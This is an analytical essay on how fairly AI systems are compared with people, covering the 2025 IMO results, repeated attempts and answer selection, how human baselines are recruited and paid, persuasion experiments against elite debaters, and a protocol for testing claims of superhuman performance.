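| AI Models Track, AI olympiad 2026 | Six hours per session | Ordinary task descriptions and data | Up to 50 submissions per problem | Automatic scoring on Kaggle | Organisers' leaderboard |

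### What a medal means under other conditions

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a post on how much such conditions matter, which Tao wrote shortly after OpenAI's announcement in July 2025. Tao imagined a national team whose leader changes the format. The leader might give the students several days per problem, rewrite the problems into a form they find easier, allow textbooks, computer algebra and the internet, or let the students work on each problem together. The leader could also steer them away from dead ends, submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that might not reliably win bronze medals under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these changed formats.

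Tao's post also describes a time machine in which students live through months while only four and a half hours pass outside. This illustrates the main problem with comparing time limits, which is that a company can run a model on more or faster processors and so fit very different amounts of work into the same four and a half hours. The organisers of computer chess matches knew this and specified the hardware. The IMO's deadline limits how long a company may take but not how much computing it may use.

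Several of Tao's changes match what Google DeepMind did in 2024, when it had extra days, a translation and a program that checks proofs. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used none of the three. Noam Brown of OpenAI stressed that its model had the students' time limits and no tools, and that the company had not built it specifically for the IMO. Google DeepMind had its answers graded officially and disclosed that it gave its model hints and a collection of solutions. Neither company disclosed how much computing it used or how many lines of reasoning it ran in parallel.

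The hints seem a fairly small advantage, because IMO students train for up to thousands of hours, largely on past problems, and their coaches teach them general strategies. The collection of solutions may have mattered more, because students can't look anything up during the exam. Brown said that OpenAI's model didn't either. In other fields, a comparison can instead be unfair because it denies people tools they normally have, such as the reference works doctors would use with a patient.

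*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but argues that they matter mainly for comparing models with each other. Almost all high school students would still score zero with most of the advantages Tao describes, so a model that scores 35 must have considerable ability of its own. This is a persuasive reply to someone who thinks the models can't do mathematics. It doesn't show that the models were better than the students they tied with, since the same advantages would help those students much more than the average student.

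Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest. One reason for this rule is that companies can keep failures secret. If ten companies each have a 20% chance of winning gold and only the winners announce a result, there is an 89% chance of at least one announcement. The public would see only gold medals and could conclude that these systems nearly always win one.

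Anyone can read the published proofs, so other mathematicians would eventually catch a lenient grader, but nobody can check the conditions under which the proofs were produced in the same way. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO's review confirmed their answers but did not cover the system that produced them. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said that the organisation could not verify how much computing the companies used, whether people were involved, or whether the results could be reproduced.

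Even the official grading was somewhat informal. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* reports that representatives of AI companies walked around the 2025 closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Coordinators normally work from confidential marking schemes and discuss the marks with each other and with team leaders. It also reports that there were no formal rules for AI participation. This informality probably matters little for a complete proof, which is either correct or not, but more for a partial one.

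The companies also disagreed about when they could announce. The activist Mikhail Samin said the companies working with the IMO had agreed to wait until 28 July or later. OpenAI, which was not among them, announced after the closing ceremony, and Brown said an IMO board member had asked only for this. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company waited for independent experts to verify its result and for the IMO's permission. Because OpenAI announced first, for two days the public had only its own account of its test conditions and marks from graders it had chosen.

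### Many attempts, one answer

A model that makes many attempts at a problem can submit the best of them, and the gain can be large. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem in any single attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

which is 81% for 32 attempts. In practice the gain is smaller, because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons.

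The model must also select a correct attempt. On average, 32 attempts would contain 1.6 correct proofs and 30.4 wrong ones. If a checker accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones, it will pass about 1.4 correct proofs and 3 wrong ones, so only about a third of the proofs it accepts will be correct. A better checker can therefore raise the score even if the proofs are no better.

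If a mathematician reads the 32 attempts and submits the best, the result includes the mathematician's skill. A few weeks before the 2025 contest, Myers (2025), who had graded Google DeepMind's answers in 2024, proposed that the AI system itself should decide which of its attempts to submit. Answers should be limited to about the length a student could write, and coordinators who had marked the students' work on the same problem should grade the submitted answers.

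Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, objects to multiple attempts even when the model itself chooses which answer to submit. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, she compares the method to several students who work separately and then meet to submit only their best solution. The students' scores would probably rise too if the rules allowed this. This is a fair objection to calling a model better than an individual student, but it is weaker if the question is what the system can do for a user, who can also run many attempts.

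The best evidence on how much these choices matter comes from tests of publicly available models on the 2025 problems. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* first chose the best of 32 solutions from each model. It then used the same models in a procedure that checks a solution for errors and revises it.

| Model | Best of 32 solutions | With checking and revision |
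|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | About 85.7%, five problems solved |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% | About 85.7%, five problems solved |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | About 85.7%, five problems solved |

The models scored between 9 and 16 of the 42 points with 32 attempts and no revision, and about 36 with revision. A tester who tried only extra attempts would have concluded that these models were far below gold-medal standard, and a few weeks of work on the procedure changed that conclusion. This is the effect of elicitation, which has no close equivalent in tests of people, except perhaps good coaching.

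The researchers argue that contamination can't explain the results of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which were released before the contest. OpenAI released GPT-5 a few weeks after the contest, so for that model the argument depends on when its training data ended. But all three models reached the same score, so a leak is unlikely to explain GPT-5's result.

OpenAI's model submitted no solution to the sixth problem in 2025. Wei said the model could tell it had no correct solution, and considered this an early sign of progress. A student without a solution would normally write something down in the hope of partial credit. But a model that can reject its own wrong proofs can make much better use of 32 attempts.

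Repeating the whole exam has a similar effect. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of the six problems, independently of the others. It solves at least five, enough for gold in 2025, in about 66% of runs. If its developers run the exam three times and report the best result, the chance of gold rises to 96%. Averaging the results avoids this increase. For example, a model that solves a problem in 40% of its attempts scores 40% on average over four attempts, but 87% if one success out of four is enough.

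The six problems on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are also too few to show much about a model's limits. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems AI systems solved that year were no harder than ones they could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. A model could therefore have improved a great deal without scoring higher.

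### Problems that nobody had solved

Researchers can avoid both leaked answers and easy exams by setting problems from current research. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, June 2026) describes First Proof, ten research-level problems that the models had not seen. The best model solved six, and top mathematicians did better. Six out of ten gives a 95% interval of about 26% to 88% for the model's success rate, so even this careful test measured its ability only roughly.

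The result was soon out of date. Aaronson's May 2026 post *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* had already described how GPT-5.5 Pro solved the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In October 2026, his post *The Mathocalypse* covered OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems.

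No model could have memorised these answers, because nobody had written them down. The models had read the mathematical literature, but so had the mathematicians who had worked on the same problems for years. Having seen the questions before may still inflate a model's score on an old exam, but it can't explain what the best systems can now do in mathematics.

Even on an open problem, a company can use far more computing than any person could match in hours of thought, and can run thousands of attempts in parallel. It can also try many problems and announce only those it solves. One correct proof is still enough to show that a system, with whatever resources it had, can solve that problem. To compare its success rate with a mathematician's, someone has to choose the problems before either side starts and report the failures too.

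## Choosing and preparing the human side of a study

Olympiads and bar exams already have hundreds or thousands of human candidates who have prepared and want to do well. Most tasks that researchers now give to AI systems have no such candidates. To find out how well people fix a bug, answer a question about a photograph or change a stranger's mind, researchers have to recruit, instruct, equip and pay participants. They then measure a human baseline, which is the performance of a described group of people on the same task as the AI system. Whom they recruit and how they instruct, equip and pay them all affect the baseline, and some of these choices can change whether the people or the AI system performs better.

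### How often researchers test people at all

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 32.4% of the papers compared the models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These shares are approximate because reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately.

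Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, examined 101 reports on benchmarks in which a model answers questions about images. Of these, 52 included no human evaluation, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. One report stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the missing details are a gap in documentation and don't show that anyone ran a study badly. Without those details, though, readers can't judge how carefully a study was run.

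According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found recurring faults in existing human baselines: small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, people and models tested on different questions, and no reporting of uncertainty.

A small sample gives an imprecise estimate of human performance. If ten people average 80% on a test, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error is 12/√10, or 3.8 points, and the 95% interval for the average runs from about 71% to 89%. A model that scores 84% has beaten these ten people's average, but the study can't show that it would beat the average of the group they came from. Adding more questions won't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from which ten people took part.

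### Who takes part

Romero and colleagues argue that "human level" means little unless researchers specify which humans they mean. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts in the field average about 70% and recent models score 85–88%. A random sample of the world's adults would score far lower than these experts, and a sample of the best specialists would presumably score higher.

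They propose defining a question's difficulty by the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. If that share is p, the difficulty level is −log(p) to some base, so with base 10 a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested the world's population, so they use a language model to adjust the scores of an existing sample for differences in age, schooling and other factors. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of its subgroups. That is a reasonable check, but the samples came from particular tests, and the extrapolation to the whole world is still a language model's estimate.

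For most claims about work, the relevant group is narrower, and what its members already know about the job matters as much as their general skill. The clearest evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of software and research tasks. They then estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They fitted the curve

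P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where σ is the logistic function, t is the time that people took on the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

If the people timed are k times slower than another group, every t in the formula is k times longer than it would be for that group, and so is h. The doubling time of the horizon stays the same, because every horizon is multiplied by the same number.

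METR's participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they lacked the background that an employee would bring to each task. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real issues from their own code to both its maintainers and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. In one case, a program crashed because it could not find a file. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81, and both solutions were usable without changes. On a harder issue, the maintainer took 20 minutes, while the contractor took 113 and produced a solution that still needed changes.

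The models' success rates on these issues matched what the contractors' times predicted but were lower than the maintainers' times predicted. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. If maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors on all tasks, that would be only 6 to 22 minutes of a maintainer's time. If horizons double every seven months, as METR estimates, models would reach any given horizon 16 to 29 months later when measured against maintainers. This small set of issues from one organisation's code can't establish the ratio, but it suggests that an employee's background knowledge can matter as much as one or two years of progress in AI.

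METR's comparison was fair in one sense, since the models had no more background than the contractors. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is best understood as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. The evidence is consistent with a claim that a model matches such a newcomer, but not with a claim that it can do two hours of an experienced employee's work, because METR gave neither side what an experienced employee knows.

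### Pay and persistence

People also need a reason to keep trying. METR offered its participants bonuses for completing a task and for finishing it faster than others. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early, because they could earn more by moving on to the next task.

METR paid its human participants for up to 8 hours a task, so one might expect them to have a time horizon of around 8 hours. When METR applied its method for measuring models to them, their horizon was about 1.5 hours, which is shorter than o3's 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues reject the conclusion that o3 had overtaken skilled professionals, because many of the human failures seemed to result from the pay scheme, interruptions or boredom.

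They dealt with the problem by estimating each task's length only from successful attempts, of which there were 286 out of roughly 460 in one of the three task sets. This creates a different bias, because long tasks look shorter than they are, which makes the models look weaker. If half the participants finish a task in 4 hours and the rest give up after 6, the task counts as a 4-hour task even though a typical participant needs longer. One of the main authors estimates, in a note that METR (2026) published, that different conventions for handling human times could change the results by more than a quarter. For example, using the ordinary average of several people's times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%, while recruiting top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would lower them.

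Good human data are scarcest for long tasks, which now matter most. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting 8 hours or more (METR, 2026). Each attempt at such a task takes a professional at least a working day, and many attempts fail. As models improve, comparisons with people therefore depend increasingly on estimates of how long the work would take.

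### What people can see and use

A person's score also depends on how researchers present the task. To measure this for questions about images, Kang and colleagues chose 960 questions from ten existing benchmarks and gave each question two possible answers, so that guessing would score 50%. They showed some images for 80 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move, and let people look at others for as long as they liked. People saw the question either only after the image or both before and after it.

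| Time with the image | Question shown | Human accuracy | Models that beat people, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% | 13 |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% | |
| Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% | |
| Unlimited | Before and after | 81.0% | 6 |

The same models can therefore look better or worse than people on the same questions. The range exaggerates the practical problem, since few researchers would show an image for only 80 milliseconds to find out how well people can answer. But a researcher could easily show the question after the image without thinking about it, and that alone lowered people's scores by 5.2 points. Most models receive the image and the question together, so people should see the question first as well.

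Screen size and zoom probably matter more on some benchmarks. V* asks about small details in large images, and its published human score is 98.95%. In Kang's study, people scored only 60.6% on a sample of its questions even under the best conditions, although they chose between just two answers. They saw each image at a fixed size and could not zoom in. Of the questions that most people got wrong but eleven of the stronger models got right, 76% came from V* and two other benchmarks, which supplied 30% of the questions in the study. Kang and colleagues suspect that people could not make out the small objects, in which case the models' advantage on these questions is over people who could not zoom. They recommend either allowing people to zoom or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

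*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tested whether doctors and AI systems could work out a diagnosis step by step, by asking questions and ordering tests. Physicians with a median of 12 years' experience diagnosed 20% of the cases correctly, at an average cost of $2,963 a case in tests and visits. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO diagnosed 79.9% at $2,397 a case, and 85.5% at $7,184. Physicians helped design MAI-DxO, but this explains little of the gap, since the language model o3 scored 78.6% by itself, though at a higher cost of $7,850 a case.

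A gap of about 60 points is too large to be luck, but its meaning depends on what resources the participants could use. In practice, a doctor who can't identify a rare disease may look it up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. A test would need to allow those options to measure how well doctors diagnose patients, because otherwise it would measure how much a single doctor remembers. Researchers need to say which they measured, and the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks them to describe the resources available to participants, how many participants there were, their qualifications and how they were recruited.

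### Experts with equal tools

Some recent studies were designed to give the human participants a fair chance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems and experts design machine-learning experiments and draw conclusions from the results. The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each expert got 4 to 16 paid hours to read about the relevant field and write a short review of it, knowing only in outline what problem they would face.

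Both sides then worked under the same conditions. The expert or model described an experiment, and a separate AI agent, the Coder, programmed and ran it without being told whether a person or a model had designed it. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8. This arrangement removed programming speed from the comparison, where it would otherwise have hidden differences in judgement. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for 40 hours, within a limit of 120 hours overall. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

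Jaffe and Sherburn compared experts and models by how much computing they needed to reach the same score. If an expert needs 20 hours of processor time to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, but its interval of 0.76 to 3.81 includes values below 1, which would mean the experts were ahead.

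At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn used only the best human attempt on each task but averaged six attempts for each model, which favoured the humans. If experts' scores on a task are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best of two attempts is expected to be 0.56s above the average, and the best of three 0.85s above it. Opus 5.5 therefore beat a baseline higher than a typical expert's score. The baseline still depends heavily on which two or three people took each task, and the interval doesn't include this uncertainty because Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by resampling the tasks and the models' attempts.

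An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. At the experts' rate of $119 an hour, $9,123 pays for at most 77 hours of work, so the experts had far more time than people get in most studies. The study may also understate what models can do, because $9,123 would pay for about 32 attempts by Opus 5.5.

The tasks may also have suited the models. Each had a clear score that the researcher could check after every experiment, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted this version and would probably have slowed down too, so nobody knows whether the gap between them and the models would have changed. The study also can't show how much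 the paid reading helped, because every expert did it.

In peer review, people have worked under good conditions without a contest. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) uses 134 reviews from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen academics to comment on colleagues' drafts before the drafts go to a journal. Reviewers knew that good work would probably bring more paid work. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. This is better evidence of the quality of a human baseline than most studies offer, because the raters had a use for the reviews.

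King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same 124 papers, once with only the paper and the human reviewers' instructions, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. The AI reviews were rated better than the human reviews on every criterion and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. The main judge was another AI model, GPT-5.5, which may prefer text written by AI. To test for this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They also asked former journal editors to judge a sample without knowing which reviews were written by AI, and the editors preferred the AI reviews too.

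King and Worthington cite two earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. These two studies and King and Worthington's used different models, reviewers and judges, so their differing results don't show how much difference better human reviewers would have made. But King and Worthington's result is harder to attribute to poor human reviewers.

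### Persuasion against prepared experts

The most thorough attempt to inform the human side comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, whose plans were published before data collection, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

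Hackenburg and colleagues recruited several kinds of persuader. Some were ordinary workers from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The researchers also ran a tournament among 1,154 Prolific workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They recruited 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals by vote, picking the ones they expected to argue best. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

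| Persuaders | Base pay per hour | Preparation | Practice conversations | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary workers | £12 | None | None | 4.7 points |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice | 3 hours | 7.2 points |
| 19 canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | None | 6.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice and about 8 paid hours | 1.5 hours | 8.3 points |
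| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | £30 | About 6 weeks' notice and 16 paid hours, in total | 7 hours, in total | 9.7 points |
| AI | | | | About 13 points |

A study that tested only ordinary workers would have found that the AI led by 8.2 points. Its lead over the debaters was 4.6 points, so almost half of the apparent advantage came from recruiting people who were not especially good at the task. The groups differ in talent, pay and preparation, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Hourly pay alone doesn't predict the results, since the canvassers earned more than four times as much as the debaters but persuaded people less.

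The bonuses were better designed than METR's to keep people motivated. Tournament winners and debaters earned up to £15 per conversation, depending on how their effect compared with the AI's, and the best four in a group won £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. They earned nothing for giving up early. The practice conversations used the same chat system and the same kind of participants as the experiment, so the debaters could get used to the conditions. However, nobody told them how persuasive they had been.

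The AI models also had help. In the first three experiments, the researchers told them to persuade by providing information, because earlier research had found this strategy the most effective.

Averages could hide a few people who are better than the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was 4 points below the AI. These estimates are rough because each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, and the statistical method pulls them towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at the 5% level, but about 16 would be by chance if everyone were exactly as good as the AI. The data show no sign of an exceptional persuader, though one may exist.

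The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could also get people to act. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. People who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser. The canvassers' firm knew the cause well, but the canvassers were working by text chat, and the stakes were low. When the researchers gave participants another £1 to divide four and a half months later, the earlier conversations with the AI and the canvassers had no detectable effect.

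The effect on opinions also faded, and five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's lead over the human persuaders had fallen to 1.5 points.

### Coaching against the AI that won

After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for a second round, and this time Hackenburg and colleagues gave them information about the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI, read the instructions it had received, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

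After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% interval of −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have increased it. The AI still led by 4.1 points, well above the top of that interval. Every returning debater had the coaching, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coaching from that of more practice.

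In the same experiment, some people talked to an AI that was limited to about the length and pace of a debater's messages. Debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, whereas the unrestricted AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The restricted AI averaged 55 words and waited about 92 seconds before each reply. Its effect was the same as the coached debaters', with a difference of 0.0 points and an interval of −1.7 to 1.6. The AI's advantage in this experiment therefore depended on writing more and faster.

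Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains most of this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their minds. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about 5 claims, judging by the size of their improvement, yet did as well as an AI that made 12. People may also make each claim more persuasive, for example by choosing ones that suit the person they are talking to, which the average number of claims doesn't measure.

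Coaching helped the debaters less than similar information helped Kellin Pelrine, who learned how to beat the Go program KataGo by studying an attacking program's games. This is probably because a Go player can use an opponent's weakness to win directly, while the debaters never faced the AI. The debaters and the AI talked to different people, so knowing a flaw in the AI's arguments didn't help a debater whose partner had not heard them. The debaters could only use their knowledge to copy what the AI did well, and no person can type 294 words in a second, as the AI did.

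The result shows that a machine can still win when researchers give people knowledge of it and measure them before and after. The debaters' defeat can't easily be put down to surprise or unfamiliar conditions, as Kasparov's in 1997 partly can. It would be a mistake to assume that the human side always loses because it was badly informed, or that it was well informed because its members were experts.

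The debaters still had to write every message from scratch. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, and the debaters could not type while waiting for a reply. Professional campaigners can paste in prepared paragraphs when they answer messages. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may have slowed people down. Since speed and length account for so much of the AI's lead, debaters with a file of prepared answers might have done considerably better.

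## A protocol for testing a claim of superhuman performance

Most rules that remove one difference between people and machines have a side effect, as the ban on pasting text did in the persuasion experiments. So before playing any games, a tester has to decide which differences to remove and which to leave in place and report.

### Seven kinds of unfairness

Canaan and colleagues call a contest unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Chess would be unfair if stronger weightlifters got better pieces, but weightlifting is fair even though it favours the strong. They list seven dimensions on which a person and a program can differ, and the table shows how a tester can address each one.

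| Dimension | What may differ | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side sees, such as a screen or a list of every unit | Restrict the program's view, or test it with and without the restriction |
| Output | The available actions, and their speed and precision | Cap the program's speed and accuracy at measured human levels |
| Experience | Time spent on this game and similar ones | Report it, since nobody can equalise it |
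| Knowledge | Access to material that others compiled, such as opening books | Allow it to both sides or to neither |
| Compute | Processing power | Fix the hardware and thinking time, and publish them |
| Psychological | Fear, joy and fatigue | Schedule rest days and short sessions |
| Common sense | Knowledge of the wider world, such as that dragons are dangerous | Report it |

Canaan and colleagues argue that no contest can be fair on all seven. Competitions between people usually regulate only input and output, with weight classes or bans on certain drugs, and treat everything else as part of a player's skill. People admire a grandmaster who calculates further ahead than a rival, but may think it unfair when a machine does the same. Compute also has no agreed unit. Even watts, which seem natural, are difficult to use because it is hard to separate the energy a brain spends on chess from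 the energy that keeps the player alive.

Attempts to make a match fair can also become absurd. Organisers could let the person use the program's opening book, then a spare board for trying out moves, then a computer for checking them, until the person was just playing the program's own moves against it. If organisers instead banned every technique that looks like mere calculation, no program's victory could count, because programs only calculate. Canaan and colleagues therefore think that only an essentially human machine could compete on completely fair terms. They also conclude that success in a single game can't establish human-level intelligence.

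This is a convincing reply to anyone who treats a match result as a measure of general intelligence, but someone claiming superhuman performance at one task has to show much less. If a program beats the best chess players because they tire and it doesn't, it still beats them at chess, and a reader who knows the schedule can take their fatigue into account. Canaan and colleagues accept that such results have value. A tester can therefore state which differences the test controlled and how, without having to make the comparison fair.

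They discuss access to the opponent under the category of knowledge. If developers may tune a program to face a particular person, they ask, wouldn't it be fair to let that person review many of its games, see a summary of its favourite openings and perhaps even inspect its source code?

### Performance, competence and the price of skill

Psychologists who compare different kinds of minds have faced a similar problem for decades. Their main tool is the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float than at objects resting on a surface, so they probably drop toys because of poor motor control.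 This kind of test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, which might only mean that their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone recommends limiting machines in the ways people are limited, limiting people in the ways machines are, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. For example, image-recognition programs labelled some patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "school bus", which looked like a bizarre error. When people were also limited to such labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict, so part of the apparent difference between them came from the answer format.

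KataGo's weaknesses show why this matters for games. It lost games by passing too early only under computer scoring, but its trouble with rings of stones persisted after retraining and a change of network type. The trouble with rings is therefore much better evidence of something the program lacks.

Human scores need the same caution. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving visual puzzles, warns that its averages come from internet workers paid at one rate, and that different incentives or time pressure could change them. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) points out a bias in how researchers read results. They often ask whether a language model's good score hides a lack of ability, as when a student cheats,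 but rarely whether a bad score hides an ability, as when a student panics.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, has a more basic objection, which is that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or training data. He imagines a program that stores a vast table of situations, each with a good action, and looks up the nearest one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, yet it would fail in any situation unlike those in the table. He proposes measuring intelligence roughly as

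(skill × generalisation) / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks, where generalisation means how far a task lies from anything the system and its developers had prepared for. To compare two systems fairly, a tester would choose tasks that both can learn, set a level of skill that both can reach, and make sure that they start with similar knowledge. The more intelligent system is the one that reaches that level with less experience.

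According to Chollet, OpenAI Five had 45,000 years of play. A professional with 10,000 hours has a little over one year, so the program had about 40,000 times as much experience. Chollet's benchmark, ARC, consists of visual puzzles that each come with about three worked examples and require little knowledge beyond what people are born with. He kept some of the puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

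*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet's accounting is useful even to someone who rejects the definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, which a table of scores would not show.

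A claim of superhuman performance is about the final level of skill, so a tester doesn't need to equalise experience. The tester should still publish how much experience each side had, because a program that needed thousands of years of play may need many more if the rules change.

### Equal conditions, or each side at its best

One approach is to test people and AI systems under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes giving both the same instructions, response format and tools. The tests would cover ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. The questions would stay private, and an independent third party would audit the tasks and results. A system's score would be the percentage of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

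Comparing a system with a representative sample of adults suits Burnell and colleagues' purpose of mapping its abilities against those of people in general. It isn't enough to support a claim that the system outperforms the best people. In a sample of 1,000 adults, a system at the 99th percentile still has about ten people ahead of it, and the best specialists probably aren't in the sample. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a representative sample won't capture the full range of human ability.

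Identical rules can also affect people and models differently. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm, unlike a person, can repeat a task indefinitely without tiring, and recommends designing studies around such differences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes comparisons that favor people, who get instructions and practice trials while models answer without any examples. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that researchers can fail to draw out people's best performance, just as they can with models, and that the resulting low baseline makes the model look stronger than it is.

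*GNN-CB* (2026), a set of machine-learning competitions, is a good example of equal rules. Participants from 18 universities submitted one final file of predictions, and the same automatic system scored people and language models against hidden answers. But *GNN-CB* gave the models fixed prompts, to measure their ability to solve the problems and not their users' skill at writing prompts, so the scores may not show the models at their best.

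The most sensible way to test a superhuman claim is to let each side prepare as suits it, within published limits, and then apply the same rules to both once the scored games begin.

### Before the first game

The tester starts by writing down the claim, including the rules of the game, the time limit, the hardware, the human players and how much they will know about the program. For example, the claim might be that a program running on one named graphics card with five seconds a move scores more than 50% against top-50 players who have had 40 hours of access to it. The tester should also write down what result would count against the claim and how to score draws and abandoned games. OpenAI counted abandoned games as wins in its public Dota 2 trial, and without a written plan readers can't tell whether a tester chose such a rule before or after seeing the results.

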